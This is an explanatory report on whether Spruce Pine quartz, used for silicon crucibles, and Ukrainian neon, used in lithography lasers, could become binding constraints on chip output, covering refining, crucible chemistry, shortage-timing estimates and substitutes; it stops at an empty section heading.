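# Spruce Pine quartz and Ukrainian neon as chokepoints in chip production

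## How quartz and neon enter the making of a chip

Mines in Spruce Pine, a small town in the mountains of western North Carolina, supply most of the world's high-purity quartz, which is natural quartz refined until only some parts per million of other elements remain. Manufacturers make it into the vessels in which they melt silicon for computer chips. Neon, a rare gas found in air, makes up most of the gas in the lasers that print circuit patterns on chips. Before 2022, two firms in Ukraine supplied about half of the neon pure enough for these lasers. Journalists and analysts often call both materials chokepoints, meaning essential inputs that come from very few places or firms.

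Russia's invasion stopped the Ukrainian neon plants in 2022, and Hurricane Helene shut the Spruce Pine quartz mines in September 2024. The growth of AI adds a different concern. In a rapid buildout, where output of AI chips and robots multiplies within a few years, some input will run short before the others. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the input whose shortage limits how much factories can produce at a given time. Whether quartz or neon could be that input depends first on what each does in chipmaking.

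### From rock to wafer

A chip starts as quartz, which is silicon dioxide. Many places can supply the quartz for this step. Smelters heat it with carbon in an electric furnace at about 2000 °C, and the carbon removes the oxygen, as Kiel University's *Producing "Nirvana" Silicon or Nearly Perfect Silicon Single Crystals* explains. The journalist Ed Conway followed quartz from Pico Sacro, a peak in northwestern Spain, for his book *Material World*. According to a review in MIT Technology Review (2024), the silicon leaves Spain almost 99% pure and goes to Germany for distillation, then to a plant outside Portland, Oregon, that grows it into crystals.

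Silicon that is 99% pure is far too impure for electronics. The trade counts purity in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.999% is five nines, or ten parts per million of impurities. Human Progress describes how chemical plants purify raw silicon further by converting it into a compound called trichlorosilane and then into very pure solid silicon, or polysilicon. Hackaday's *Mining and refining pure silicon* (2021) puts the best polysilicon at eleven nines, or one foreign atom in 100 billion. Conway puts finished wafers at up to ten nines, or one in ten billion.

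Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, but a chip needs one continuous crystal. Most manufacturers grow it by the Czochralski process, which Siltronic, a German wafer maker, describes. Operators melt polysilicon in a quartz crucible and add a trace of boron, phosphorus or a similar element to set the silicon's electrical behaviour. They dip a pencil-thin seed crystal into the melt, rotate it and slowly pull it upwards. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic arrangement and forms a heavy cylinder, called an ingot, beneath it. Wire saws cut the ingot into hundreds of wafers at once, and other machines grind, etch and polish each wafer until it is extremely flat.

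Spruce Pine quartz is used to make the crucible that holds the molten silicon. The melt is hotter than 1,400 °C, and at that heat impurities from a poorer crucible would leach into the silicon and undo the refining, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*. Spruce Pine quartz is the purest natural quartz known, and the society rates it at five nines. A wafer is ten nines pure, so the crucible has about 100,000 times the share of impurities of the crystal that comes out of it.

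After the hurricane, the market research firm Techcet said in Semiconductor Digest that some Spruce Pine quartz can also go into polysilicon, but that crucibles are the real constraint. The same quartz goes into tubing and other fused-quartz parts for chip factories. Sibelco, the larger of the two companies at Spruce Pine (the other is The Quartz Corp), lists this use next to crucibles in *High Purity Quartz*. The float-zone method of growing crystals needs no crucible, because a coil melts a hanging rod of silicon from below. Siltronic recommends this method for power components, which switch large currents, but makes a large portion of its crystals by the Czochralski method.

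### From wafer to printed pattern

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, describes the process. Machines lay down a thin film (deposition), coat it with a light-sensitive resist (photoresist), project a pattern onto the resist (lithography), remove the film along that pattern (etch) and fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts (ionization). The fab repeats these five steps many times before it cuts up the wafer and packages the chips, the sixth step.

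Neon is used only in that step. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines a machine can print, and since the 1980s the industry has used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light from excimer lasers. These are pulsed gas lasers in which two elements that do not normally combine form a short-lived molecule that gives off light as it breaks apart. ASML's *Light and lasers* lists the two pairings in use, krypton and fluorine at a wavelength of 248 nanometres and argon and fluorine at 193. *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (2022), a two-page briefing by Samantha DeCarlo and Samuel Goodman of the US International Trade Commission, explains that neon is the buffer and carrier gas mixed with each pair.

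The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, at 13.5 nanometres. They produce it by hitting droplets of molten tin with laser pulses 50,000 times a second, so the light comes from a tin plasma and not from an excimer laser. Advanced chips still depend on neon because fabs use EUV for the finest layers and print many of the others with DUV.

Neon is extracted from air, which contains 18 parts per million of it. An air separation unit cools air until it liquefies, then splits it into oxygen, nitrogen and rare gases. DeCarlo and Goodman note that only the largest units capture neon, and those have usually stood beside steelworks, which need the oxygen. These units produce crude neon, an impure mixture that specialist firms then purify to 99.999%, which the Royal Society of Chemistry gives as the standard for lasers.

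Neither quartz nor neon ends up in the chip as an ingredient, though popular accounts often get this wrong. Morphy wrote in *Two mines in North Carolina are key suppliers* that digital devices around the world contain a small piece of Spruce Pine quartz, and quoted a mine manager to the same effect. The devices actually contain silicon that was held in a crucible made from that quartz. A little of the crucible wall dissolves and leaves oxygen in the crystal, but the rest becomes waste after the ingot is finished.

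Quartz crucibles are single-use, so making more ingots takes more crucibles. That makes it weak reassurance that the quartz is not a directly consumed raw material, as one participant objected in a debate on the forum LessWrong, *Point of failure semiconductor grade quartz*. A better reason for reassurance is that a fab or wafer maker can try to use less quartz or neon per chip without redesigning the chip, which it could not do with the silicon.

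### Where the worry came from

On 11 March 2022, Alexandra Alper (2022) of Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* that Ingas, in besieged Mariupol, and Cryoin, in Odessa, had stopped work. Together they had made an estimated 45% to 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade neon. Lita Shon-Roy, the president of Techcet, told Alper that the largest chipmakers might have stocks for two months or more, but that many others had no such buffer. An executive at the market intelligence firm Supplyframe estimated that starting production elsewhere would take nine months to two years. Taiwan's economy ministry, however, said that Taiwanese firms had safety stocks and that it expected no supply problem in the near term.

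The worry about quartz owes most to Conway's 2023 book. Conway asked what would happen if a landslide destroyed the single road down from the two mines. An industry veteran described a worse scenario, in which a crop duster releasing the right powder over both mines could end the world's production of semiconductors and solar panels within six months. Conway declined to name the powder. The secrecy around the mines added to the story's appeal. In the New Statesman's (2023) retelling, technicians visiting one mine wore blindfolds on the way to and from the machines they serviced.

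In March 2024 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with a large following, posted a page of Conway's book with the comment that "the modern economy rests on a single road in Spruce Pine, North Carolina." The remark spread widely. Tom's Hardware's *The world's semiconductor industry hinges on a single quartz factory* also reported that Mollick conceded in the same thread that manufacturers can make quartz of similar purity synthetically. He expected a few years of "pretty catastrophic" disruption while they scaled up production.

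Six months later the hurricane arrived, and it seemed to be the accident Conway had imagined. Conway now wrote, in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, that replicating the purity, consistency and quantity of Spruce Pine's quartz would take months and possibly years. But Conway told Michigan Public (2024) that Spruce Pine was one of a few places in the world with such quartz, and that the others include Russia and Brazil. This differs from the "sole supplier" description in Mollick's post.

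### Five conditions

These warnings differ in strength, but they share a structure. For a chokepoint to hold back chip production, five things have to be true together:

1. The input is necessary: production stops without it.
2. Its supply is concentrated in a few places or firms.
3. No substitute arrives in time.
4. Stocks are too small to cover the wait.
5. New supply of the same material is too slow.

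Most popular accounts show that quartz and neon are necessary and that their supply is concentrated, but leave readers to assume the other conditions for a chokepoint. Both materials are necessary, at least for the methods that fabs and wafer makers use today. But losing a concentrated supply of a necessary input may do no harm if users can stretch what they have or hold enough in stock. The remaining conditions on the list depend on time, which the sources estimate only loosely, at "months, possibly years" for quartz and nine months to two years for neon. Even a supplier with gas to sell cannot help at once, because a chipmaker tests any new material or supplier before accepting it. DeCarlo and Goodman estimate that this process, called qualification, takes 3 to 18 months for laser gas.

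### How long until a shortage

A short formula ties the matters of time together for the case of a sudden loss:

$$T = \frac{C}{s - m}$$

The number of months until users run short is *T* = *C* / (*s* − *m*). *C* is the stock, measured in months of normal use, *s* is the share of normal supply that is lost, and *m* is the share that users make up by using less and turning to other suppliers. We divide by *s* − *m* because the stock shrinks by that fraction of a month's normal use each month.

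If there is a three-month stock, half the supply is lost, and savings and other suppliers cover a fifth of normal use, *T* is 3 / (0.5 − 0.2), or 10 months. Without savings or other suppliers, it would be 6 months. If *m* reaches *s*, the stock stops shrinking and there is no shortage.

On Alper's figures for neon, with two months of stock and half the supply gone, users who do nothing run short after four months, well before new plants could open even on the nine-month estimate. But they would have to save or replace only about 28% of normal use to last nine months, and about 42% to last two years. The alarm of March 2022 therefore depended heavily on how much neon the fabs could save or buy elsewhere, a figure hardly anyone was reporting. If all supply vanishes and nobody replaces any of it, *T* equals *C*, so "within six months" in the crop-duster remark amounts to a guess that the whole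 chain, from quartz sand to finished wafers, holds about six months of stock.

The formula makes the situation look better than it is. It treats *m* as available from the first day. If qualification delays the extra supply in the first example by four months, users consume two of their three months of stock while they wait, and the shortage comes after a little over seven months instead of ten. The formula also pools everyone's stock, although small fabs with thin reserves run out first. Finally, it leaves out panic buying, which takes material away from those who need it now. Shon-Roy had already heard rumours in March 2022 of companies trying to build up inventory.

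*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) defines "time to survive" as the longest a system can run without loss of performance after one supplier or stage fails. It compares this with "time to recover", which is how long that stage takes to return to full function. The rule of thumb in Supply Chain Dive is that survival time should exceed recovery time at every facility. When the researchers applied their model to 4,534 of Ford's supplier sites, they found that a failure would have had no effect at 2,773 of them and a very high impact at 408. Some of the largest exposures were in parts on which Ford spent relatively little, so low spending on an input is not evidence that losing it would be harmless. Neon fits that pattern, since DeCarlo and Goodman put the whole US market for excimer laser gas at only about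 40 million dollars.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers tend to underestimate recovery time, and the supply chain takes time to refill after a factory reopens. In Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), David Simchi-Levi cites work with the car-parts maker Denso, which found that recovering from a 10-day stop at a semiconductor wafer plant could take six to twelve months.

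A surge in demand differs from a sudden loss of supply because there is no breakdown to repair. If monthly use of a material rises each month by 2% of its starting level while supply stays flat, a three-month stock would cover the difference for about 17 months. By then, the monthly gap would be about 35% of the starting level and still growing.

A lasting surge in demand, however, gives investors a reason to build. Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told Alper that companies might not invest in new neon production if they thought the 2022 shortage was temporary. The year before the hurricane, Sibelco announced that it would spend 200 million dollars to double its quartz capacity at Spruce Pine, with another 500 million to follow between 2024 and 2027. Morphy reports that the company cited demand for the product. The war and the hurricane were both sudden losses of supply,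 so even if both did little harm to chip production, that would not show whether mines and gas plants could keep up if chip output multiplied within a few years.

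## Why crucibles need pure quartz, and what could replace it

Quartz makes up 12% of the earth's crust, according to The Quartz Corp's *Geology*, but very little of it is suitable for crucibles. Spruce Pine owes its position partly to its rock and partly to decades of refining experience. To replace it, a rival could learn to refine quartz but would first have to find the right rock.

### How the Spruce Pine rock formed

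As Africa and North America converged about 380 million years ago, the heat of their collision melted rock 9 to 15 miles down, and pressure forced the melt into cracks in the older rock around it. Glover and Taylor (2008), in *Spruce Pine Mining District*, estimate that the melt took 100 million years to cool and crystallise. It formed eight bodies of granite-like rock, each covering 1 to 20 square kilometres, and hundreds of veins of pegmatite, a much coarser rock, in and around them. *Petrogenesis of the Spruce Pine pegmatites, North Carolina* traces both rocks to a single magma, because their minerals and chemistry match.

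Popular accounts attribute the purity of Spruce Pine quartz to a lack of water. The reporter Eduardo Medina, for instance, wrote in 2025 that the minerals crystallised deep underground, away from water. This explanation has some merit, because quartz that grows from hot, watery fluid traps droplets of it, often salty. In 2008 the Geological Survey of Norway examined vein quartz from three Australian sites and could not find a droplet-free spot even a fifth of a millimetre across.

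But Spruce Pine was not completely dry. A tenth of its rock is mica, a mineral whose crystals contain hydroxyl (oxygen bound to hydrogen). Susina, Swanson and Christiansen also found fluid droplets along healed fractures in the quartz itself (*Characterization of a Ultra High Purity Quartz Deposit, Spruce Pine Mining District*).

Only some of the granite bodies at Spruce Pine yield quartz that refiners can bring to the highest grade. Susina and colleagues compared the mineral composition and oxygen isotopes of rock from a mine that produces such quartz with those of rock from elsewhere in the district. Their main result was that none of these measurements distinguished the two, which is hard to reconcile with a simple geological explanation. Mining companies test a granite body by digging up to 100 tons of rock and running it through the plant.

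This makes prospecting slow, even near a proven mine. It also weakens the claim that no comparable deposit exists, because a proper test takes 100 tons of rock and a working refinery, and few prospectors have both.

### What refining removes

Spruce Pine rock is about 65% feldspar, 25% quartz and 10% mica. Glover and Taylor recount that miners sorted it by hand until 1949, when local companies and public laboratories developed a chemical method of separating the minerals. For years the miners wanted the feldspar and mica and threw the quartz away. Some of the quartz still has ordinary uses, such as white sand for the bunkers at Augusta National golf course.

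*Assessment of High Purity Quartz Resources* (Haus, Prinz and Priess, 2012), written by employees of a German firm that designs refining plants, gives the most detailed public description of refining. The first step is to break the rock into grains, which can contaminate the quartz. In one sample, ordinary crushers raised the iron content from 4.9 to 464 parts per million (ppm) because metal wore off the machinery. High-voltage pulses, which split the rock along the boundaries between crystals, left only 1.3 ppm.

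The next step is froth flotation. Workers stir the grains into water with chemicals that make feldspar and mica repel water, then blow air through the tank. The feldspar and mica cling to the bubbles and rise, while the quartz stays below. Magnets pull out iron-bearing grains. Hydrofluoric acid then etches the surface and tiny cracks of the quartz, where impurities collect. Finally, the refiner heats the sand to between 1,000 and 1,200 °C in chlorine or hydrogen chloride gas, which draws out sodium and potassium. Separate heating drives off trapped fluid that would otherwise form bubbles in the glass.

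Haus and colleagues measured one sample before and after the chemical steps. Sodium fell from 3.1 to 0.2 ppm and potassium from 1.0 to below 0.1. Aluminium stayed at 21 ppm, while titanium fell from 1.2 to 1.1 and lithium from 2.2 to 1.6. Aluminium and titanium atoms replace silicon atoms inside the crystal, where acid and gas hardly reach them. Refiners can clean the surface of a quartz grain very well, but they need rock that is already low in aluminium and titanium.

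Lithium seems to be a partial exception, and the companies' secret processing methods may matter more here than the geology. The Geological Survey of Norway lists 0.9 ppm of lithium in the standard grade of Sibelco's IOTA quartz and less than 0.02 ppm in a premium grade, IOTA 8. This difference suggests a treatment that removes lithium much better than the one Haus and colleagues tested. Rick Singleton, who directs mining at Sibelco, told Medina that the process was rigorous and proprietary. He also called the old story about blindfolded repairmen an exaggeration, though visitors do sign non-disclosure agreements.

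### How pure is pure enough

Geologists call quartz "high purity" if its crystals contain less than 50 ppm of foreign elements in total. Crucibles need purer quartz, and Haus and colleagues give the limits as 10 ppm for aluminium, 0.1 ppm for each other metal and 15 ppm in total. The table compares both standards with products on sale in the 2000s, using figures the Geological Survey of Norway compiled from a trade magazine and the makers' data. The last column, from Momentive Technologies' *Fused Quartz Rods*, shows a synthetic glass. All figures are in ppm by weight.

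| Element | High-purity limit | Crucible limit | IOTA Standard | IOTA 8 | Norwegian NC3X | Chinese B1 | Synthetic glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 25 | 10 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 15 | 0.02 |
| Titanium | 10 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 | <0.02 |
| Lithium | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | <0.02 | 0.8 | 1.2 | <0.05 |
| Sodium | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | <0.05 |
| Potassium | 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | <0.04 | 0.3 | 5 | <0.05 |
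| Calcium | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | <0.05 |
| Iron | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | <0.03 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Boron | 2 | – | 0.08 | <0.04 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Phosphorus | 5 | – | 0.1 | 0.05 | – | – | – |

Spruce Pine's premium grade, IOTA 8, exceeds the 0.1 ppm crucible limit, with twelve times the permitted titanium and five times the permitted calcium. The limit therefore cannot be a hard rule for every metal. It fits the alkali metals much better, since IOTA 8 meets it for lithium, sodium and potassium. For solar crucibles, *Structural evolution of water and hydroxyl groups* gives a looser limit of under 20 ppm for metals within the crystal.

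The limits differ because the elements do different kinds of damage. Boron, aluminium and phosphorus shift silicon's conductivity away from the level the grower set. Iron and copper create sites in the crystal where electric charge leaks away. Sodium and potassium move easily through hot material and can shift the voltage at which a transistor switches. Alkali metals also damage the crucible by making its glass crystallise faster.

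### What molten silicon does to the wall

To make a crucible, manufacturers spread quartz sand around the inside of a spinning mould and melt it with an electric arc. Pumps draw gas out of the inner part as it melts, leaving a clear layer almost free of bubbles. The outer part keeps its bubbles and looks milky. The wall is about a centimetre thick. One patent, *Silica Crucible With Pure And Bubble Free Inner Crucible Layer*, describes a clear layer 2 to 6 mm thick. The clear layer touches the silicon, while the outer layer provides strength and spreads the heat.

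Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, and the crystal-growing process runs at about 1,500 °C. At that temperature the crucible wall slowly dissolves, releasing oxygen and any impurities in the quartz into the melt. How fast it dissolves depends on the wall's temperature, the crucible's rotation speed and the currents in the melt. Chip wafers need a little oxygen because it forms tiny clusters in the crystal that trap stray metals, but too much causes defects.

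Solar manufacturers keep crucibles hot for several hundred hours, so the glass softens and the walls can sag. Water in the glass makes this worse by breaking the bonds between silicon and oxygen atoms that hold the glass together. It also helps bubbles in the glass grow. If a bubble escapes into the melt and reaches the growing crystal, the atoms can lose their single, regular arrangement. Growers call this structure loss, and it can ruin the rest of the ingot.

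In *Fused Quartz Crucibles for PV Applications*, Di Sabatino, Hansen and colleagues (2026) compared three types of crucible to test the effect of the sand. They cut samples from new crucibles and from crucibles that had each produced one solar ingot in an industrial furnace. Two types used purer sand, with 69% less potassium, 72% less calcium and 87% less iron than the standard type. Bubbles grew in all three, but only the standard type showed significant growth in the clear inner layer. The type made with pure, fine sand did best.

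The result supports the case for purity, but other differences between the crucibles may also have affected it. The best crucible differed from the standard one in grain size as well as chemistry. The other pure crucible used coarse sand like the standard one, but it spent much less time in the furnace, so that comparison isn't fair either. One of the researchers works for The Quartz Corp.

The hot glass also turns into cristobalite, a crystalline form of silica. Liu and Carlberg found that where silicon touches the wall, the glass dissolves and cristobalite grows, with a thin film of liquid silicon between them. A smooth, even layer of cristobalite helps by stiffening the wall, but a patchy one can flake off into the melt and cause structure loss. Manufacturers therefore coat the inside with barium, which makes the cristobalite start growing everywhere at once.

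The outside of the crucible crystallises too. Warden, Gaweł and colleagues heated pieces of a commercial crucible to 1,500 °C for three hours on different supports (*Cristobalite Formation in Fused Quartz Crucibles for Czochralski Silicon Production*, 2024). Graphite produced the thickest crystalline layer, while with silicon carbide the layer was only about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Purity is therefore one of several factors in how long a crucible lasts, and furnace operators control some of the others.

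### From the wall to the wafer

The oxygen in a finished wafer can be used to estimate how much of the crucible wall dissolved. An article in Semiconductor Digest puts the oxygen level at 24 to 33 atoms per million silicon atoms. *Semiconductor core fibres* gives a similar level, about 10<sup>18</sup> atoms per cubic centimetre, or 20 per million.

Take 30 per million. Each unit of silica (SiO₂) supplies two oxygen atoms and weighs 60.1 units against 28.1 for a silicon atom, so the dissolved wall must come to at least

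$$30 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{60.1}{28.1} \approx 32$$

parts per million of the silicon by weight, or 32 grams per tonne. This is a minimum, because most of the oxygen never reaches the crystal. By the usual textbook estimate, about 99% of it escapes from the surface of the melt as silicon monoxide gas. The true figure is then nearer 3.2 kg of wall per tonne of silicon.

Suppose the wall is IOTA 8, with 7 ppm of aluminium. Those 3.2 kg bring 22 milligrams of aluminium into a tonne of silicon, or 22 parts per billion. Freezing silicon rejects most foreign atoms, and for aluminium only about 0.002 of the concentration in the melt enters the crystal. That leaves

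$$22 \times 0.002 \approx 0.045$$

parts per billion. A wafer of ten nines may contain 0.1 parts per billion of impurities in all, so this aluminium uses up nearly half of the allowance. The Chinese B1 sand, at 15 ppm, would use up all of it.

A crucible that is 99.999% pure can be used to grow a silicon crystal that is 99.99999999% pure because little of the crucible wall dissolves and the crystal excludes most of the dissolved impurities as it grows. These impurities build up in the remaining melt, so the last part of the ingot is less pure than the first.

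The sum understates the danger from alkali metals, because they can move through hot glass and reach the melt even from parts of the wall that never dissolve. A crucible 80 cm across and 50 cm deep, with a wall 1 cm thick, weighs about 39 kg and might hold 300 kg of silicon. If all the lithium in such a crucible made of IOTA Standard reached the melt, its concentration there would be about 117 parts per billion, compared with 3 from dissolving alone. The concentration in the crystal would be about a hundredth of that, or roughly 1 part per billion, which is ten times the whole allowance. With IOTA 8, the same worst case puts less than 0.03 parts per billion in the crystal.

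Real crucibles surely don't release all their lithium, but the calculation suggests why the premium grade contains so little and why the Norwegian sand, NC3X, falls short. NC3X nearly matches IOTA 8 in aluminium and has less titanium, but it has at least 40 times as much lithium.

### Synthetic silica

Synthetic silica is far purer than natural quartz because manufacturers make it from chemicals that they can purify before any solid forms. *Fumed Silica-Based Ultra-High-Purity Synthetic Quartz Powder via Sol–Gel Process* reports less than 0.1 ppm of metals in synthetic powder, against up to 10 ppm in natural quartz. Glover and Taylor's guide states that every computer chip in the world depends on Spruce Pine quartz. Its claim that no other quartz can match Spruce Pine's may hold only for natural quartz.

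Manufacturers already widely fuse a layer of synthetic quartz onto the inside of natural-quartz crucibles for semiconductor ingots, according to *Ultra-Low-Bubble-Density Quartz Glass Enabled by Stepwise Calcination of High-Purity Synthetic Quartz Powder*. This layer keeps the molten silicon from touching Spruce Pine quartz.

The molten silicon also doesn't dissolve through the synthetic lining to the natural quartz behind it. At 3.2 kg per tonne, a 300 kg melt dissolves just under a kilogram of glass. That is a layer about a quarter of a millimetre thick over the inside of the example crucible, well short of the patent's 2 mm minimum for the lining. The natural quartz still has to stay stiff and be low in alkali metals, which can migrate through the lining. But the usual explanation for needing pure quartz, that a less pure crucible would dissolve into the silicon and spoil it, applies mainly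 to crucibles without a synthetic lining.

A crucible wall made entirely of synthetic glass would be pure enough, but it may not be stiff enough. Synthetic powder tends to retain hydroxyl, which softens the glass and helps bubbles grow, so manufacturers have to bake it out. Warden and colleagues caution that synthetic glass crystallises differently from glass made of natural sand, so results for one do not carry over to the other. A wafer maker would have to test a fully synthetic crucible as a new product, even though its ingredients are better.

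Cost looks like a smaller problem, at least for chips. Haus and colleagues put refined natural quartz at up to 5 euros per kilogram in 2012. At that price, the sand in a 39 kg crucible is worth about 200 euros. If synthetic powder cost 20 times as much, the powder for each crucible would cost about 3,900 euros. A 300 kg melt yields some 1,170 wafers if half of it ends up in 300 mm wafers of about 128 grams each. The switch would then add a little over 3 euros per wafer, a small part of its selling price. Solar manufacturers, who sell their wafers for a fraction of a euro, could absorb much less of an increase.

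Volume is the harder constraint. If the synthetic lining is 2 mm of a 10 mm wall, a fully synthetic crucible takes about five times as much synthetic powder. Chemical plants would have to expand about fivefold to replace the natural quartz in crucibles that already have a synthetic lining, and by more to supply those that don't. Ethan Mollick guessed that disruption would last a few years while synthetic production grew, which is plausible on these numbers, though he offered no calculation.

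### Growing silicon without a quartz crucible

Float-zone crystals, grown without a crucible, are extremely pure and contain almost no oxygen. But only surface tension holds the molten part of the rod in place, so the melt is more likely to spill as the rod gets wider. Commercial float-zone wafers stop at 200 mm across, so they don't fit the machines in advanced chip factories, which are built for 300 mm wafers. The lack of oxygen also makes the wafers weaker and leaves them unable to trap stray metals.

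Crucibles could also be made of a different material. Sturm, Trempa and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Stability of Novel Crucible Systems*, tested graphite and silicon nitride crucibles with a dense coating of silicon nitride. The melt did not soak into the coating and dissolved at most 50 micrometres of it. The crucibles broadly met the safety requirements for industrial use, but the researchers want more work on particles that drift through the melt. They were also aiming to produce oxygen-free silicon, which suits power components better than processors. This is laboratory work that no wafer maker could use in a crisis.

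### Quartz from other places

Several countries have good quartz. Brazil led the world in the early 1970s, when workers sorted rock crystal by hand and exports passed 10,000 tonnes a year. In 1974 the government banned the export of unprocessed lumps, and Haus and colleagues judged in 2012 that Brazil had permanently lost its lead, partly because the quality varied widely. They thought poor infrastructure held back Madagascar and Angola. The three Australian deposits had promising crystals, with average aluminium between 10 and 23 ppm, but a refiner would first have to remove an enormous number of salty droplets from them.

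Norway appears to be the closest alternative to Spruce Pine. A plant at Drag has refined local quartz since 1996, and its NC3X grade, with about 12 ppm of total impurities, was within the 15 ppm limit for crucibles. A flood in North Carolina would not stop production at Drag, but the plant does not give buyers another supplier, because in 2011 the Norwegian business became part of The Quartz Corp, which also operates at Spruce Pine.

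Russia has quartz deposits in the Urals, and a plant at Kyshtym supplied 60% of the high-purity quartz that the Soviet Union used for clear glass in microelectronics and optics. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing*, Russian Quartz LLC is the only producer outside the two Spruce Pine companies with quartz good enough for semiconductor crucibles, and it produces modest volumes.

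After the hurricane, Techcet expected other quartz to fill only part of the supply gap. The firm wrote in Semiconductor Digest that this quartz would cost much more to purify and would still be less pure than Spruce Pine's. The lower purity may matter less for crucibles with a synthetic lining.

Estimates of how long a new refinery would take vary widely. Yinan Wang, a geologist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told the news outlet Hunterbrook it would take several months. Murray Lines, an Australian minerals consultant, told Medina that China would need years, and that even then the quartz might not be as good. Lines was responding to the Chinese government's announcement in April 2025 that it had found high-purity quartz on the mainland.

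Lines is probably closer. Even Sibelco planned to take from 2023 to 2025 to expand at Spruce Pine, where it already had the ore, staff and process. A newcomer would have to develop all three and then persuade customers to accept the product. Haus and colleagues describe customer acceptance as several rounds of tests with growing quantities of material, often repeated for each type of product. They do not say how long this takes, but each round for a crucible requires making the crucible, growing a crystal in it and checking the wafers.

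### Jiangsu Pacific Quartz

Jiangsu Pacific Quartz, China's most advanced quartz producer, shows how uneven this progress can be. In September 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that a Chinese memory chip maker had approved the company's quartz parts for its 300 mm production lines. The analyst TP Huang believes the customer is CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Jiangsu Pacific Quartz made the parts from sand it had purified itself, so China now has a largely domestic supply chain for them.

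The approval covers material for furnace tubes, which surround wafers during heat treatment, but not for crucibles. Furnace parts typically need quartz of 99.995% to 99.999% purity, while crucibles need more than 99.999%, with tighter limits on particular elements. The difference in overall purity is small, but Pacific Quartz still cannot make crucibles good enough for semiconductor wafers.

The company has supplied quartz parts to two of the largest makers of chip equipment, Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan, since 2019 or 2020, but it has not progressed from furnace parts to semiconductor crucibles. A crisis would give wafer makers a stronger reason to test its sand, perhaps behind a synthetic lining, and to accept more failed ingots during testing. But a company starting from furnace-grade quartz would still have to remove the last traces of alkali metals and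 show that its crucibles keep their shape.

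## Why lasers need neon, and how far its use can be cut

Neon makes up the same tiny share of the air everywhere, whereas good quartz is found in only a few places. The lasers that print chips leave neon chemically unchanged, and fabs have usually vented it back into the air. A neon shortage therefore comes from a lack of equipment to collect, purify and reuse it. The harm from a shortage would depend on how much gas the lasers need and how much of it fabs can save.

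### How the laser makes light

The gas fills a metal chamber at several times atmospheric pressure, between two long electrodes. Each pulse begins when capacitors discharge through the gas for tens of nanoseconds. In an argon-fluoride (ArF) laser, fast electrons knock electrons out of argon atoms, leaving positive ions. Slower electrons attach to fluorine molecules and split them, producing negative fluorine ions. The argon and fluorine ions combine into argon fluoride, a molecule that holds together only in an excited (high-energy) state.

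Within a few nanoseconds the molecule gives off that energy as ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, and its two atoms fly apart before it can absorb the light again. Light passing a molecule that is still energised makes it emit more light of the same wavelength. Mirrors send the light back through the gas, which strengthens it on each pass. Krypton-fluoride (KrF) lasers work the same way but emit at 248 nanometres. The fastest lithography lasers fire about 6,000 pulses a second, while a fan blows fresh gas between the electrodes.

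Neon is not part of the molecule. *Why there's a neon shortage* (Jones, 2022) describes it as a carrier that does "almost nothing" except serve as a collision partner. These collisions matter because the two ions have too much energy when they meet and would separate again unless a third atom carried some of it off. Neon also keeps the discharge even, whereas too much fluorine or argon would shrink it to a narrow spark. Fluorine also absorbs some of the ultraviolet light, while neon lets it through. Neon atoms hold their electrons so tightly that the discharge wastes little energy on them.

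Jones concludes that no other material has the right properties. As a claim about physics, this is slightly too strong, since some excimer lasers run on helium, though generally with weaker output. But it seems right for the lasers that fabs own, because their makers designed them around neon.

SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* (2023) puts neon at 96% to 97.5% of the mixture. In an ArF laser, most of the rest is argon, with about 0.1% fluorine and a trace of xenon. The xenon has to stay within 2 parts per million (ppm) of a 10 ppm target, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Redefining Resource Efficiency in Lithography*, a notice for a talk by the Japanese equipment maker Kanken Techno. Neon of the usual 99.999% purity may contain up to 10 ppm of impurities, which could equal the xenon dose.

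### Why the gas wears out

Fluorine attacks the electrodes and the chamber walls, and the discharge knocks material off them. Over time the mixture loses fluorine and gains water, oxygen and carbon tetrafluoride, a very stable compound. These contaminants weaken the laser's pulses. Jones writes that operators have to replace the gas after only weeks, even though the neon in it has not degraded.

A laser takes in fresh gas in two ways. During an injection, it adds a little new gas and releases a little of the old while it keeps running. During a refill, it empties the whole chamber and fills it with new gas. Kanken Techno attributes more than 90% of gas use to injections.

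Laser makers seldom publish how much neon one laser uses in a year, but it can be roughly estimated from the savings claimed for a recycling system. Tom's Hardware's *Gigaphoton debuts neon recycling system with claimed 50% recovery rate* reports that one unit from Gigaphoton, a Japanese laser maker, saves up to 470,000 litres of neon a year on ArF lasers. If that is half of what the connected lasers use, together they use 940,000 litres a year. An earlier model served up to five KrF lasers (Gigaphoton, 2016). If the new one also serves five, each laser uses about 188,000 litres a year, or roughly 160 kg.

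The number of lasers per recycler is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against total demand. Techcet estimated, in Alper's report for Reuters, that chipmaking used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, enough for some 3,400 lasers at 160 kg each. If each recycler served only one laser, that amount would supply fewer than 700. Gigaphoton, one of only two companies that make these lasers, had shipped 1,000 a decade earlier (Gigaphoton, 2011). The other company is Cymer, which belongs to ASML.

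### Which layers still need these lasers

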